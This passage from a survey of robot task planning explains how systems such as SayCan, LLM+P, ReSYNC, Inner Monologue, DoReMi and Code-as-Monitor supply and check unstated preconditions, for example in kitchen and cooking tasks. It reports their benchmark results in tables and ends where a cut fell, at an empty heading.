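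SayCan has supplied a step that the request left out, which is finding the sponge. STRIPS would have needed a written precondition that the sponge be within reach. SayCan instead gives picking up the sponge a low success estimate when the sponge is out of reach. On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues show a real case in which the language model scored picking up the sponge highest, but the success estimate changed the choice to finding one.

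The success estimate can rule out a step, but it can't be used to find the right replacement. If the language model had scored "find a sponge" at 0.01 instead of 0.3, the product of that step's two scores would have been 0.009, and the robot would have grabbed at a sponge that wasn't there. SayCan doesn't work backward from a blocked step to the one that would unblock it, so it depends on the language model giving the missing step a reasonable score.

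### Only one kind of estimate was learned

In the August 2022 version of SayCan, the robot had learned from experience when picking things up would work, but not when its other skills would.

| Skill | Source of the success estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | Learned value function |
| Find an object, go to a place | Distance, using locations the robot already had |
| Put down an object | Always 1 |
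| Open, close or use a drawer | A rule that all drawer skills are possible beside the drawer |
| Done | Always 0.1 |

Ahn and colleagues had to rescale the learned value before the program could use it as a probability. Values of 0.2 or below became 0, and values of 0.5 or above became 1.

SayCan's robot carried out "find a sponge" by driving to coordinates it already had, so it did not have to search. With the maximum distance set at 100 metres, anything in an ordinary kitchen would score close to 1. In an unfamiliar home, a robot would have to look for the sponge, and its chance of success would depend on whether the home had one.

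The researchers fixed the feasibility score for putting an object down at 1 because they found that the language model already placed that step after picking up. For this step, the language model, the "say" half of SayCan, supplied the unstated condition that the robot must be holding something.

Drawers are a better example of a missing step, because they raise the same problem as BakeBot's oven door. The rule gives "put the orange juice in the drawer" the same chance of success whether the drawer is open or shut, so it cannot make the robot open a shut drawer first. The language model had to supply that step, and Ahn and colleagues helped by adding examples to the prompt in which the robot goes to the drawers, opens one, puts the juice in and closes it. SayCan then planned all three drawer tasks correctly in every attempt but completed only a third of the attempts, mostly because the arm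 didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

SayCan's main prompt had 17 examples, most of which begin by finding the object. In a text-only test with 50 instructions, SayCan planned 10% correctly with no examples, 64% with one and 88% with all 17. Much of the difficulty without examples was in knowing when to stop, since 52% of those plans were correct if they didn't have to end in "done". Even so, SayCan includes unstated steps partly because people wrote such steps into the prompt.

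### 101 instructions in an office kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen, where the robot had also learned its skills. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and two of the three had to approve. There are two sets of results because the researchers replaced the language model between releases. The April 2022 version used FLAN, and the August version used PaLM, a larger model. (The web page for the conference submission of *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) still gives the April figures, so both sets are in circulation.)

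The researchers also tested two planners without success estimates. One chose whichever skill the language model scored highest. The other let the model write freely and matched each step it wrote to the most similar skill, which is roughly the method of Huang and colleagues.

| | FLAN (April) | PaLM (August) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SayCan, planned correctly | 70% | 84% |
| SayCan, carried out correctly | 61% | 74% |
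| Highest language score only, planned | 38% | 67% |
| Free text matched to skills, planned | 43% | 74% |

Replacing FLAN with PaLM improved the robot's performance by 13 points without changing the idea behind the system. Ichter and Hausman report that the success estimates halved PaLM's planning errors, which is correct relative to the baseline with a 67% planning success rate. Compared with letting PaLM write freely, the estimates raised planning success from 74% to 84%, or by about ten instructions. They helped FLAN much more, so the estimates seem to matter less with a better language model.

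The April results by type of instruction show where the estimates helped.

| Type of instruction | Number | Planned | Carried out | Planned by language score only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single skill | 15 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Vague noun ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| Vague verb ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| Actions spelled out | 15 | 100% | 87% | 20% |
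| Varied starting situations | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Requests from the public | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 47% | 33% | 20% |

The row on starting situations is the closest to a test of unstated preconditions. One instruction was to put a coke can down on the far counter. The robot might start beside the user, at the table with nothing in its hand, at the table holding the can, or already at the counter with it. The same instruction requires different steps in each case. SayCan planned 7 of the 11 instructions in this row correctly, compared with 2 for the language score alone. PaLM writing freely got 4, so the stronger model still had trouble with a situation it couldn't observe. Eleven instructions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is in the expected direction.

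The gap between SayCan and the language score alone was largest when the instruction spelled out the actions, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". SayCan planned all of these correctly, compared with 20% for the language score alone. Even these instructions omit a step, going to the apple. FLAN probably gave "pick up the apple" a high score because the phrase was in the instruction, and with no success estimate to lower that score, the plan began with a step the robot couldn't do yet. Ahn and colleagues don't give this explanation, but they note that the order of steps was more consistent when the model wrote freely.

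Long tasks were the hardest, and most of their failures came from the language model ending the plan too early, for instance after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Across all the instructions, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. In the real office kitchen, the April version planned 74% of 46 instructions correctly and carried out 65%, about the same as in the copy of the kitchen.

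### Steps that work but shouldn't be taken

A success estimate measures only how likely a skill is to work if the robot tries it now. The chance of picking up a sponge is the same whether the sponge is clean or has just been used to wipe the floor. A robot with a skill for switching on the oven would probably score that skill near 1 even with a frying pan inside, because the pan doesn't stop the switch from working.

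Nothing would lower the score for putting dough on the ungreased biscuit tray either. SayCan's success estimates can therefore prevent many immediate failures, but they do little to prevent latent ones. The language model might still suggest greasing the tray if the list includes a skill for it. If it doesn't, SayCan can't grease the tray, and unlike BakeBot, it doesn't hand the job to a person. When someone reported a spill, the robot brought them a sponge but didn't wipe up the spill, because it had no skill for wiping.

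SayCan's estimate of whether the robot can carry out a step considers only that step. Picking up the biscuit tray scores well when the oven is closed, even though a one-armed robot holding the tray can't open the door. The language model can sometimes make up for this. Ahn and colleagues report that a robot asked to bring rice chips from a drawer took them out, set them on the counter to free its only arm, closed the drawer and picked them up again. SayCanPay, a later system, added a third score for how much an action contributes in the long run.

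SayCan also had little ability to recover if a skill failed despite a high score. It made new estimates before each step, but it recorded the failed step in the dialogue as completed. A follow-up called Inner Monologue added reports of success and failure to the dialogue.

In *ConceptBot*, Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025) tried to make the second score reflect more than feasibility. Their program looks up each object in ConceptNet, the knowledge graph that Chen and colleagues had used for comparison, and a language model uses the results to label the object with properties such as fragile or dangerous. The program then asks the language model for the next action five times and multiplies each action's share of the answers by a score that falls if the object is hard to detect, too big for the gripper, fragile or dangerous. An optional check rates the risk of combining objects, and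 it gives an aluminium tray and a microwave the worst rating.

| Type of task | SayCan | ConceptBot | ConceptBot without ConceptNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous request | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit request | 31% | 87% | 64% |
| Task with a safety risk | 15% | 76% | 58% |

The 31% comes from a simulation, not from Google's robot. Leanza and colleagues reran SayCan with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and a simulated arm that could only pick things up and place them. They ran ten trials of each of ten implicit requests. If several plans would work, they counted only the safest and most stable as correct, a standard that ConceptBot was designed to meet and SayCan wasn't. ConceptNet accounts for 23 points of the 56-point difference on implicit requests, so more than half came from other parts of ConceptBot.

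"Implicit" here also refers to what the person wants, which is different from what the robot must do first. For the request "I got the plate dirty!", the correct answer was to hand the user a sponge, and SayCan lost marks for putting the sponge on the plate. For "I would like a hollandaise sauce", ConceptBot put an egg, a lemon and some butter in a bowl. Leanza and colleagues count this as the correct plan, although it didn't include cracking the egg. SayCan often failed to identify the right ingredients.

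The safety tasks are more relevant to latent failures, since SayCan would put the aluminium tray in the microwave, while ConceptBot usually made safer choices. But ConceptBot's designers picked its standard labels in advance, such as "fragile" and "poisonous", and did not include "dirty". ConceptBot could also fail to act on a correct label. In one test, it identified plastic and wax in transfer paper but still put it in a paper-only bin.

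### What replaced SayCan

SayCan is now a historical system. Epoch AI, a research group, describes large pretrained robot models as the default for manipulation, and Google's robots no longer choose steps as SayCan did, by multiplying two scores for each step on a fixed list. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a vision-language model that processes continuous video, plans the steps and passes each one to a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements. The vision-language model also tracks the progress of each step and can retry one that fails. Google DeepMind (2026) released it in July alongside new action models, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer action model in November.

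Newer systems still use one model to decide what to do and another to do it. Developers still specify which tools the planning model can call, but a tool can now be an action model that accepts instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has to list every object and movement beforehand. These systems no longer use a separate number for each skill's chance of success, so the planning model also has to judge from the video whether a step is possible.

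## Can a planner fill the gaps once the preconditions are written down?

SayCan relied on its language model to suggest the missing steps, and nothing in the system checked that one step made the next one possible. Planning programs have made that check since STRIPS, but they need a goal written in a formal language, and people give instructions in English. From about 2023, several groups used a language model to translate the instruction into that language and a planner to work out the steps.

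*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version that uses two PDDL files. The domain file defines the actions the robot can perform, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects in the room, the starting facts and the goal. GPT-4 writes the problem file from an English description, a planner called Fast Downward searches for a sequence of actions, and GPT-4 translates the result into English. A person writes the domain file beforehand, so the preconditions don't come from the language model.

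### Boiling water in an empty pot

Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*, used the same division of labour to cook real food. They wrote 17 PDDL actions for a two-armed robot in a kitchen with a stove and a tap. These action definitions are enough to work through one line of their broccoli recipe, "Bring a pot of water to a boil".

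The language model turns the line into a function such as `boil(water, boiled-water)`. A fixed rule then replaces the function with the effect of the matching action, which becomes the goal, and adds that the robot's hands must be empty at the end. In simplified notation, the goal and the action look like this:

```
(:goal (and (boiled water) (hand-empty arm1) (hand-empty arm2)))

(:action boil
  :precondition (and (in water pot) (at pot stove)
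                     (robot-at stove) (stove-on pot))
  :effect (boiled water))
```

Suppose the empty pot is on the stove, and the robot is at the counter with a measuring cup in front of it and nothing in its hands. The stove and the tap are off. Only one of the four preconditions holds, the one about the pot's position. The planner can meet the others with this plan:

| Action | Why the plan needs it |
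| --- | --- |
| Pick up the measuring cup | The robot can collect water only in the cup |
| Move to the sink | The tap is there |
| Open the tap with the other hand | Water must be running |
| Fill the cup | The pot needs water |
| Close the tap | The robot may not move while the tap is running |
| Move to the stove | The pot is there |
| Pour the water into the pot | `boil` needs water in the pot |
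| Switch on the stove | `boil` needs the stove on |
| Boil the water | The recipe asks for it |
| Put down the cup | The goal requires empty hands |

The recipe names one of these ten actions, and the planner supplied the other nine.

The stove comes on late because Kanazawa and colleagues allowed the robot to move only when the tap and the stove are both off, presumably to keep it from leaving a hot stove unattended. If it switched the stove on first, it would have to switch it off again before going for water. The same precondition prevents the robot from fetching an egg from the counter while the butter melts. However, no rule requires water in the pot before the stove comes on, so the planner could just as well turn on the stove before adding the water, briefly heating an empty pot.

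### Two dishes from new recipes

The researchers taught GPT-4 the translation by putting three simplified egg recipes in the prompt, each with a hand-written list of cooking functions. There were ten functions in all, including pouring, stirring and boiling. The other seven PDDL actions cover things that recipes rarely mention, such as holding objects, moving around and opening the tap. The program plans for one function at a time, starting from the state of the kitchen after the previous one.

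In a planning test with the poached-egg recipe, the pot started empty, and the planner added steps to fetch a measuring cup and fill it at the tap. When the researchers put all the tools and ingredients on the counter instead, the plans for the same three recipes included more trips. The plan depends on where things are in the particular kitchen, which is the main advantage over asking a language model for a complete plan from the recipe alone.

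The planner can also make up for some translation errors. Some of the other language models in the comparison left out pouring the broccoli into the pot, but `boil` requires the food to be in the pot, so the planner can restore that step. But it can't correct a wrong goal. When the researchers merged the lines of the broccoli recipe, GPT-4 translated boiling as `cook`, which requires a frying pan, so a planner given that goal would put the broccoli in the pan.

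The robot also has to recognize when food has changed state, such as when butter has melted. For this, the researchers used CLIP, a vision-language model that turns an image into a list of numbers. A person marked the moment of change in a few recordings, and a simple classifier learned to tell images before the change from those after it. While cooking, the robot acts as soon as the classifier labels an image "after".

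With three training recordings for each change, the classifier was about 4 seconds late for melting butter, 1 second early for boiling water and 7 seconds early for a cooked egg. Each figure comes from a single test recording, so these results are weak evidence of how reliable the classifier is. Because the robot acts on the first positive image, one wrong label can end a step too soon.

The robot then cooked two dishes that were not in the prompt, an egg fried in butter and broccoli boiled and then sautéed. The researchers ate both and found them tasty, although the robot probably judged too early that the butter for the broccoli had melted. They don't report a success rate over repeated attempts.

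People had also removed much of the difficulty beforehand. They taught the robot its arm movements and put the egg and the butter in bowls. They deleted the steps for cracking and serving eggs from the recipes, so the system never had to work out that someone must crack the egg.

### What the guarantee covers

If both files are accurate, the planner's plan is guaranteed to be executable and to reach the goal, and a separate program called VAL can check this. Plans that a language model writes directly have no such guarantee.

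Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table counts any correct plan, even if it is longer than necessary.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Move objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Rearrange blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Change tyres | 15% | 90% |
| Store crates | 25% | 85% |
| Build towers | 0% | 20% |
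| Paint floor tiles | 0% | 0% |

In the cocktail tasks, GPT-4 on its own reused shot glasses without cleaning them. The planner can't make that mistake if a clean glass is a listed precondition. LLM+P also planned for a real one-gripper robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. Although nobody had mentioned putting the bottle down, the plan had the robot carry it to the side table, put it down, throw away the can and pick the bottle up again, which saved a second trip.

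GPT-4's scores are out of date. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reported a prompting method that let language models beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. But newer models still make the errors that planners rule out. In *SIMMER*, the simulated kitchen test, 74 of the 100 plans that GPT-5.4 wrote on its own broke at least one listed precondition.

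LLM+P did even worse on the same 100 tasks. It produced no plans, whereas 13 of GPT-5.4's own plans had no errors. *SIMMER* attributes this to the translation into PDDL, which "cannot capture the implicit constraints". This explanation is probably incomplete, because leaving out a constraint usually makes a planning problem easier to solve. If nobody lists a clean cutting board as a precondition, the planner has more plans to choose from.

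A missing starting fact is a more likely cause. If the problem file doesn't include the knife in the drawer, the planner can't produce a plan that involves slicing an onion. Most of LLM+P's original failures had this cause. In the floor-painting tasks, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the planner found no solution. The cooking tasks involve about 32 objects on average, so a translator has many chances to leave out a fact. Having that many objects may also make the search too slow. The published results don't separate these causes.

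One response is to have another language model look for the missing facts. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes a program that works back from each action's preconditions to the starting facts that would enable the action, and adds any that are missing. It is instructed to add only facts that must be true according to the task description. A household robot would need that limit. Otherwise, the program could add "the oven is empty" just because the plan requires it.

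A problem file can also have a solution but describe the wrong task. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1 mini write problem files and revise them up to twice. To pass, a file had to be valid PDDL, lead to a plan that VAL accepted, and be judged by a second language model to match the description. On tasks involving time or quantities, both common in recipes, 73% of the files passed but only 7% matched a hand-checked reference.

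Many of the other files may still have been usable, because the match had to be almost exact. In a small manual check, however, 3 of the 12 files that the second model had accepted misstated the task, and 8 that it had rejected were faithful. More recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed the same gap between passing the checks and matching the reference.

### Who writes the preconditions

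In all these systems except SIMMER's language-only planners, the planner's guarantee depends on a domain file that somebody has to write. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 draft it. The model received a description of the robot and of one action at a time, and wrote that action's preconditions and effects, inventing the vocabulary as it went. The program then repeated the process with the full vocabulary, because GPT-4 might not account for a cupboard being closed until it has defined an action for opening one.

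Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters, conditions and effects | GPT-4 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Parcel logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Changing tyres | 13 | 108 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors on the same actions. The two domains where GPT-4 did best come from public planning competitions, so their files may have been in its training data. GPT-4 made more than two errors per action in the household domain, which is closer to what a cooking robot needs.

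Three of the 59 errors were in the PDDL syntax, and the other 56 were factual mistakes such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's definition of picking up an object from a piece of furniture omitted the condition that nothing is stacked on top of the object. Winograd had written that condition into SHRDLU by hand.

People corrected the factual errors in plain English, for example by telling GPT-4 that an item can no longer be picked up after being mashed. Fixing all 56 errors took 59 messages. The person doesn't need to know PDDL but does have to notice the mistake. The action descriptions had also already stated some of the constraints. When Guan and colleagues gave only minimal descriptions of the household actions, they counted about 45 errors, but they used a looser standard, checking only whether the preconditions and effects connected the actions properly.

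On 27 household tasks, GPT-4 produced correct plans for 15% on its own and 48% with error feedback from VAL, a plan checker. The planner Fast Downward, using the corrected definitions, solved 95%, and it failed only when GPT-4 mistranslated the goal. These tests assumed perfect knowledge of the starting state, which a robot in a real home wouldn't have.

Even with corrected definitions, the planner sometimes had the robot put a knife down on the toaster. GPT-4's own plans rarely did anything so odd. Someone who noticed the problem could forbid it with a rule that applies throughout the plan. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, use such rules to keep blocks off fragile ones, and the same notation works for a toaster:

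```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x - object) (not (on ?x toaster)))))
```

PDDL files can also cover hygiene. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a meal-preparation domain with an action that cleans the workspace and removes a fact called `cross-contamination-risk`. PDDL can express many of the conditions that recipes omit, but someone has to think to include each one, and extra rules can make the planner's search harder.

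Researchers have reduced human correction but not eliminated it. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) improves a model's draft using automatic feedback, but needs example problems with known plans. *UniPlan* (2026), a system for household robots, lets its language model select the actions relevant to a task from an expert's domain file, but not invent new ones.

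### Closing the fridge

Bachner and Gamliel kept a hand-written domain file and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for what was missing from the file. The planner runs first. If it finds a plan, the model checks the plan for lapses of common sense. If it doesn't, the model looks for a gap in the domain file.

The beer task from earlier, where the model added an eighth step to close the fridge, is an example of the first case. The researchers then made closing the fridge a soft goal, meaning it is optional but carries a reward. Suppose each action has a cost of 1 and the reward for closing the fridge is 2. The seven-step plan has a net cost of 7 and the eight-step plan 8 − 2 = 6, so the planner picks the eight-step plan. If the reward were 0.5, the eight-step plan would have a net cost of 7.5 and the fridge would stay open.

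With the soft goal enabled, the planners chose the eight-step plan. The paper reports a change in plan length of under 5%, but going from seven steps to eight is a 14% increase. A soft goal suits steps that should follow the main goal, because the robot can still deliver the beer if the fridge door jams open, whereas a hard goal would make the whole task impossible.

For the second case, the researchers deleted the action that starts the microwave and asked for hot soup. Fast Downward reported that it couldn't solve the problem, but not why. The language model correctly identified the missing action. It also suggested a complete plan, which Bachner and Gamliel call correct:

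```
move to microwave → open door → put soup in → turn on microwave
→ wait → take soup out → close door
```

Although the model found the gap that the researchers had made, this plan turns on the microwave with the door open, violating a precondition that nearly everyone knows. It also has no step for carrying the soup back to the counter, which the goal required.

According to the abstract, the system succeeds more often than planning without the language model, but the evidence consists of individual examples like these two. The system also stores its repairs for reuse, so it would repeat a bad repair whenever the same problem came up.

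### Adding to the list after a failure

The main objection to this approach, made by McCarthy, is that the list of preconditions will always be incomplete and the planner can't detect that. One reply is that the list doesn't have to be complete at the start, because a robot can add to it when something goes wrong.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats finding preconditions as a learning problem. The program tries an action, then records the states before and after it and whether it succeeded. If a robot can't open the oven with both hands full but can with one hand free, it can infer that a free hand is a precondition. However, the program starts with a fixed vocabulary, so it can't learn a condition it has no term for.

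*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSYNC, a system that adds new terms. In one simulated task, a robot has to pick up a hammer, and its planner treats every object as reachable. The hammer is in a closed drawer, so the grasp fails. The robot then learns by trial and error to pull the drawer open, which lets it continue with the task.

ReSYNC now has a new skill, but its planner has no rule for when to use it. The program next looks for a condition that explains why pulling helped. Both "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" fit the evidence, so it generates more simulated examples, including open, empty drawers, to distinguish between them. It adds the better condition to the relevant preconditions, and the planner can then have the robot open a drawer before reaching into it.

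On new arrangements of the first drawer task, ReSYNC succeeded 96% of the time. A method that used the learned skill only after a failure succeeded 1% of the time, although it had managed 68% on the arrangements it trained on. The new precondition evidently made the skill useful in situations the robot hadn't met. Across four simulated domains, ReSYNC averaged 70% on new tasks.

Li and colleagues had to arrange training tasks that would make the robot fail, and they assumed it could detect each failure and identify the object responsible. Both assumptions hold for a closed drawer, which stops the robot's hand, but not for an ungreased tray, where every action counts as a success. To learn the missing precondition, the robot would have to notice the biscuits sticking and trace the problem to a step it should have taken before putting the dough on the tray.

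## How does a robot notice during a task that a precondition is not met?

A robot can learn from a failure only if it notices it. A planner such as STRIPS predicts what each action will change, but the gripper may miss the object, or somebody may shut the oven door while the robot is fetching the tray. Checking a plan against the world while carrying it out is called execution monitoring.

The robot can check before, during and after each action. Write $\hat{s}$ for the state that the robot observes, which may differ from the state the planner predicted. For an action $a_i$ that takes the world from state $i-1$ to state $i$, the checks are

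$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & \hat{s}_{i-1} \models \mathrm{pre}(a_i) \\
\text{during:}\quad & \hat{s}_t \models \mathrm{keep}(a_i) \ \text{ at every moment } t \text{ while } a_i \text{ runs} \\
\text{after:}\quad & \hat{s}_i \models \mathrm{eff}(a_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". When the robot puts the biscuit tray in the oven, the preconditions are an open door and a tray in the hand. While it moves, the door has to stay open and the tray has to stay level. Afterwards the tray should be in the oven and the hand empty.

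### Reading a plan from the end

Fikes's program for carrying out STRIPS plans on the robot Shakey ran only the part of a plan that the task still needed, and repeated parts when necessary. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the format that makes this possible, the triangle table. An action's preconditions are in the row to its left, and its effects are in the column below it (Robert Wilensky, lecture slides).

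In this table for part of the biscuit plan, each row lists what a step needs, and the columns show where each condition comes from.

| Step | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Open the door | hand free | | | | |
| 2. Pick up the tray | hand free, tray on counter | | | | |
| 3. Put the tray in | | door open | tray in hand | | |
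| 4. Close the door | | | | hand free | |
| Goal | | | | tray in oven | door closed |

To find out whether it can start at step 3, the robot takes row 3 and every row below it, and keeps only the conditions that held at the start or result from steps 1 and 2. That leaves "door open" and "tray in hand". The robot can ignore "tray in oven" because step 3 will make it true. Fikes and colleagues called such a set of conditions a kernel.

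The robot tests the goal first and stops if it already holds. Otherwise it tests the kernel for step 4, then step 3 and so on, and runs the first step whose kernel holds. It repeats this process after every action.

| What the robot observes | What it does next |
| --- | --- |
| The door is already open and the tray is on the counter | Skips step 1 and picks up the tray |
| The tray has slipped back onto the counter | Repeats step 2 |
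| Somebody has put the tray in the oven and left the door open | Skips to step 4 and closes the door |
| The door has swung shut and the tray is in the robot's only hand | Finds no step that fits, and needs a new plan |

Checking kernels also lets the robot catch some problems early. Suppose the oven door swings shut just before the robot picks up the tray. Both preconditions of step 2 still hold, so a robot that checked only those would pick up the tray and then have no free hand to open the oven. The kernel for step 2 includes the open door because step 3 requires it, so the robot goes back to step 1 while its hand is still free.

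A kernel contains only the conditions that the rest of the plan uses, so the robot can ignore irrelevant changes, such as a moved chair. But it can't check for a condition that the engineer left out, such as a greased tray.

Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, later proposed extending the tables into a general language for programming robots. The tables still depended on something to supply facts such as "door open". *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* describes a planner with its own monitor and assumes that new information arrives already expressed as logical statements. The paper acknowledges that this assumption avoids the difficult problem of producing those statements from sensor readings. Since 2022, researchers have tried to solve that problem with language models and vision-language models.

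### Reporting results to a language model

SayCan recorded failed steps as completed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) corrected this by adding reports to the text that the model uses to choose the next skill. After each skill, a success detector adds a line stating whether the skill worked. Another component can add a list of the objects in view. The model can also generate questions about the room, which a person answered in the experiments.

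The researchers tested this on SayCan's robot in the office kitchen, in some runs deliberately making skills fail.

| Kitchen tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Manipulation with driving | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Manipulation with driving, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
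| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44% | 44% |

Over all 120 trials, SayCan succeeded 31% of the time and the full system 60%. However, a person supplied the object lists, so the full system's result depended partly on human perception. A separate test with a robot arm at a table used only automatic reports. The arm finished 90% of its stacking and sorting runs with both kinds of report, 45% with object lists alone and 40% with success reports alone. A version that looked at the table once and then followed its plan finished 20%. Without fresh object lists, the robot tended to miss things that had been hidden at the start, and without success reports, it didn't retry failed grasps.

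A robot can complete a step and later undo its result. In a simulated task that required stacking all the blocks, a robot arm sometimes knocked over a tower after passing the check on the step that built it. Reports on the latest step raised the arm's success rate from 4% to 10%, whereas a running description of which parts of the goal currently held raised it to 26%.

If the detector reports a failure that didn't happen, the robot tries again and loses time, but if it misses a real failure, the model goes on planning as if the step had worked. Huang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes ignored correct reports and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

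### Checks written into the plan

Inner Monologue mostly checks what has just happened. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, had a language model write preconditions into the plan itself, along with a remedy for each. The model receives a list of available actions, a list of objects and a few example plans, all in the form of a Python program, and writes a new plan in the same style. In condensed form, the plan for putting salmon in a microwave ends like this:

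```
check: salmon in hand       otherwise: find salmon, grab salmon
check: close to microwave   otherwise: find microwave
check: microwave open       otherwise: open microwave
put salmon in microwave
```

If the microwave is closed, the robot opens it and continues without calling a planner. If it is already open, the robot skips this remedy. The remedies have preconditions of their own, but nothing checks them. In this plan, the robot is already holding the salmon when it opens the microwave, which would be a problem for a robot with only one hand.

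Singh and colleagues tested the plans in VirtualHome, on ten tasks with five runs each. They also varied whether the programs included comments, short notes in English on what the next few lines are for. These are the results with GPT-3:

| Plan includes | Tasks completed | Goal conditions met | Actions that could run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments and checks | 34% | 65% | 84% |
| Comments only | 28% | 56% | 82% |
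| Checks only | 30% | 58% | 65% |
| Neither | 18% | 42% | 68% |

With comments in place, the checks added three successes in 50 runs. They hardly changed the share of actions that could run, which is odd for a method meant to repair unmet preconditions. One likely reason is that the robot could check only the conditions GPT-3 generated, so a condition missing from the model's plan was probably missing from its checks too.

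For each check in these tests, the program pulled the relevant facts from the simulator's records and asked the language model whether the condition held, so the robot didn't have to see anything. Singh and colleagues left the checks out when they used a physical arm because real-world perception is uncertain.

### Watching while the robot moves

A robot that drops a box while carrying it across a room should notice before it reaches the other side. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a constraint for each step, which is a condition that must hold while the robot carries out that step. When the robot walks to a table after picking up a box, the constraint is that it is still holding the box. When the robot stacks blocks, the number of constraints grows with the tower. For example, while the robot fetches the green block, the red one must stay on the brown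 one.

The vision-language model BLIP-2 checks the camera image every 0.2 seconds and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether each constraint holds. If any output is "no", the robot stops its current skill, and the planning language model makes a new plan with the violated constraint added to its prompt. Asking BLIP-2 about one specific condition worked better than asking it for general descriptions of the scene, which were often vague or left out the relevant object.

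Guo and colleagues compared this with a version of Inner Monologue that received perfect feedback, but only at the end of each step. These are the results for a simulated humanoid robot under the heaviest disturbances:

| Task | Perfect check after each step | DoReMi | DoReMi with extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk past obstacles | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Carry a box | 96% in 61 s | 94% | 96% in 37 s |
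| Collect food | 96% in 46 s | 37% | 91% in 35 s |

When the robot was carrying a box, continuous checking mainly saved time, because a robot that finds on arrival that it has lost the box can still go back for it. Success depended on continuous checking when there were obstacles, because a robot that checks only at the end of a step will already have walked into the obstacle, and even perfect information comes too late to help.

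The food task had more objects in view, and BLIP-2 often misjudged it. The test images fell into two groups by correct answer, and before extra training the model got 27 of 105 wrong in one group and 8 of 33 in the other, about a quarter of each. Guo and colleagues don't specify which group contained the violations. Training the model on 128 labelled images reduced the errors to 6 and 1. On a physical humanoid, the same kind of training raised the success rate for collecting food from 20% to 90%, although that robot exchanged data with the models only once a second.

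Many conditions in a kitchen concern distances and angles, which vision-language models judge poorly from a single picture. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, therefore used the large model to write a measuring program instead of asking it the same question repeatedly. One of their tasks is to move a pan of bread to the stove without losing the bread:

1. GPT-4o looks at images from two cameras and writes the next subgoal. It lists conditions that must hold during the movement, such as a level pan, and conditions for the end, such as the pan being above the stove.
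2. A second model finds the relevant parts of the objects and reduces them to points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o writes code that takes the positions of these points and computes whether each condition holds. For the level pan, the code might allow a tilt of up to 15 degrees.
4. Tracking software follows the points while the robot moves, and the code runs continuously without another call to GPT-4o. If a condition fails, the code returns the reason and the robot replans.

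A robot holding a pan of bread can tell from the distance between the two that the bread has already fallen out. If it also monitors the pan's tilt, it can notice the problem earlier and correct its grip while the bread is still in the pan.

In simulated stacking with the largest placement errors, Code-as-Monitor succeeded 63% of the time and DoReMi 40%. When the robot had to stop after sweeping half the blocks into an area, Code-as-Monitor succeeded 75% of the time and DoReMi 17%. The gap was wider in this task because DoReMi's model had trouble counting blocks in a picture, while Code-as-Monitor used a program to count points inside the area.

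An inaccurate monitor can be worse than none. Over 40 runs of the tea-pouring test, the robot's ordinary controller succeeded 7 times with no monitor, 16 times with Code-as-Monitor and never with DoReMi. Zhou and colleagues attribute DoReMi's failures to misjudgments of the teapot's tilt. In the stacking task, DoReMi sometimes wrongly detected that a block had fallen and made the robot repeat a finished step.

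Code-as-Monitor can measure only what shows up in the positions of tracked points, so it can detect a tilted pan but not a cold oven or a dirty sponge.

### Rules for the whole task

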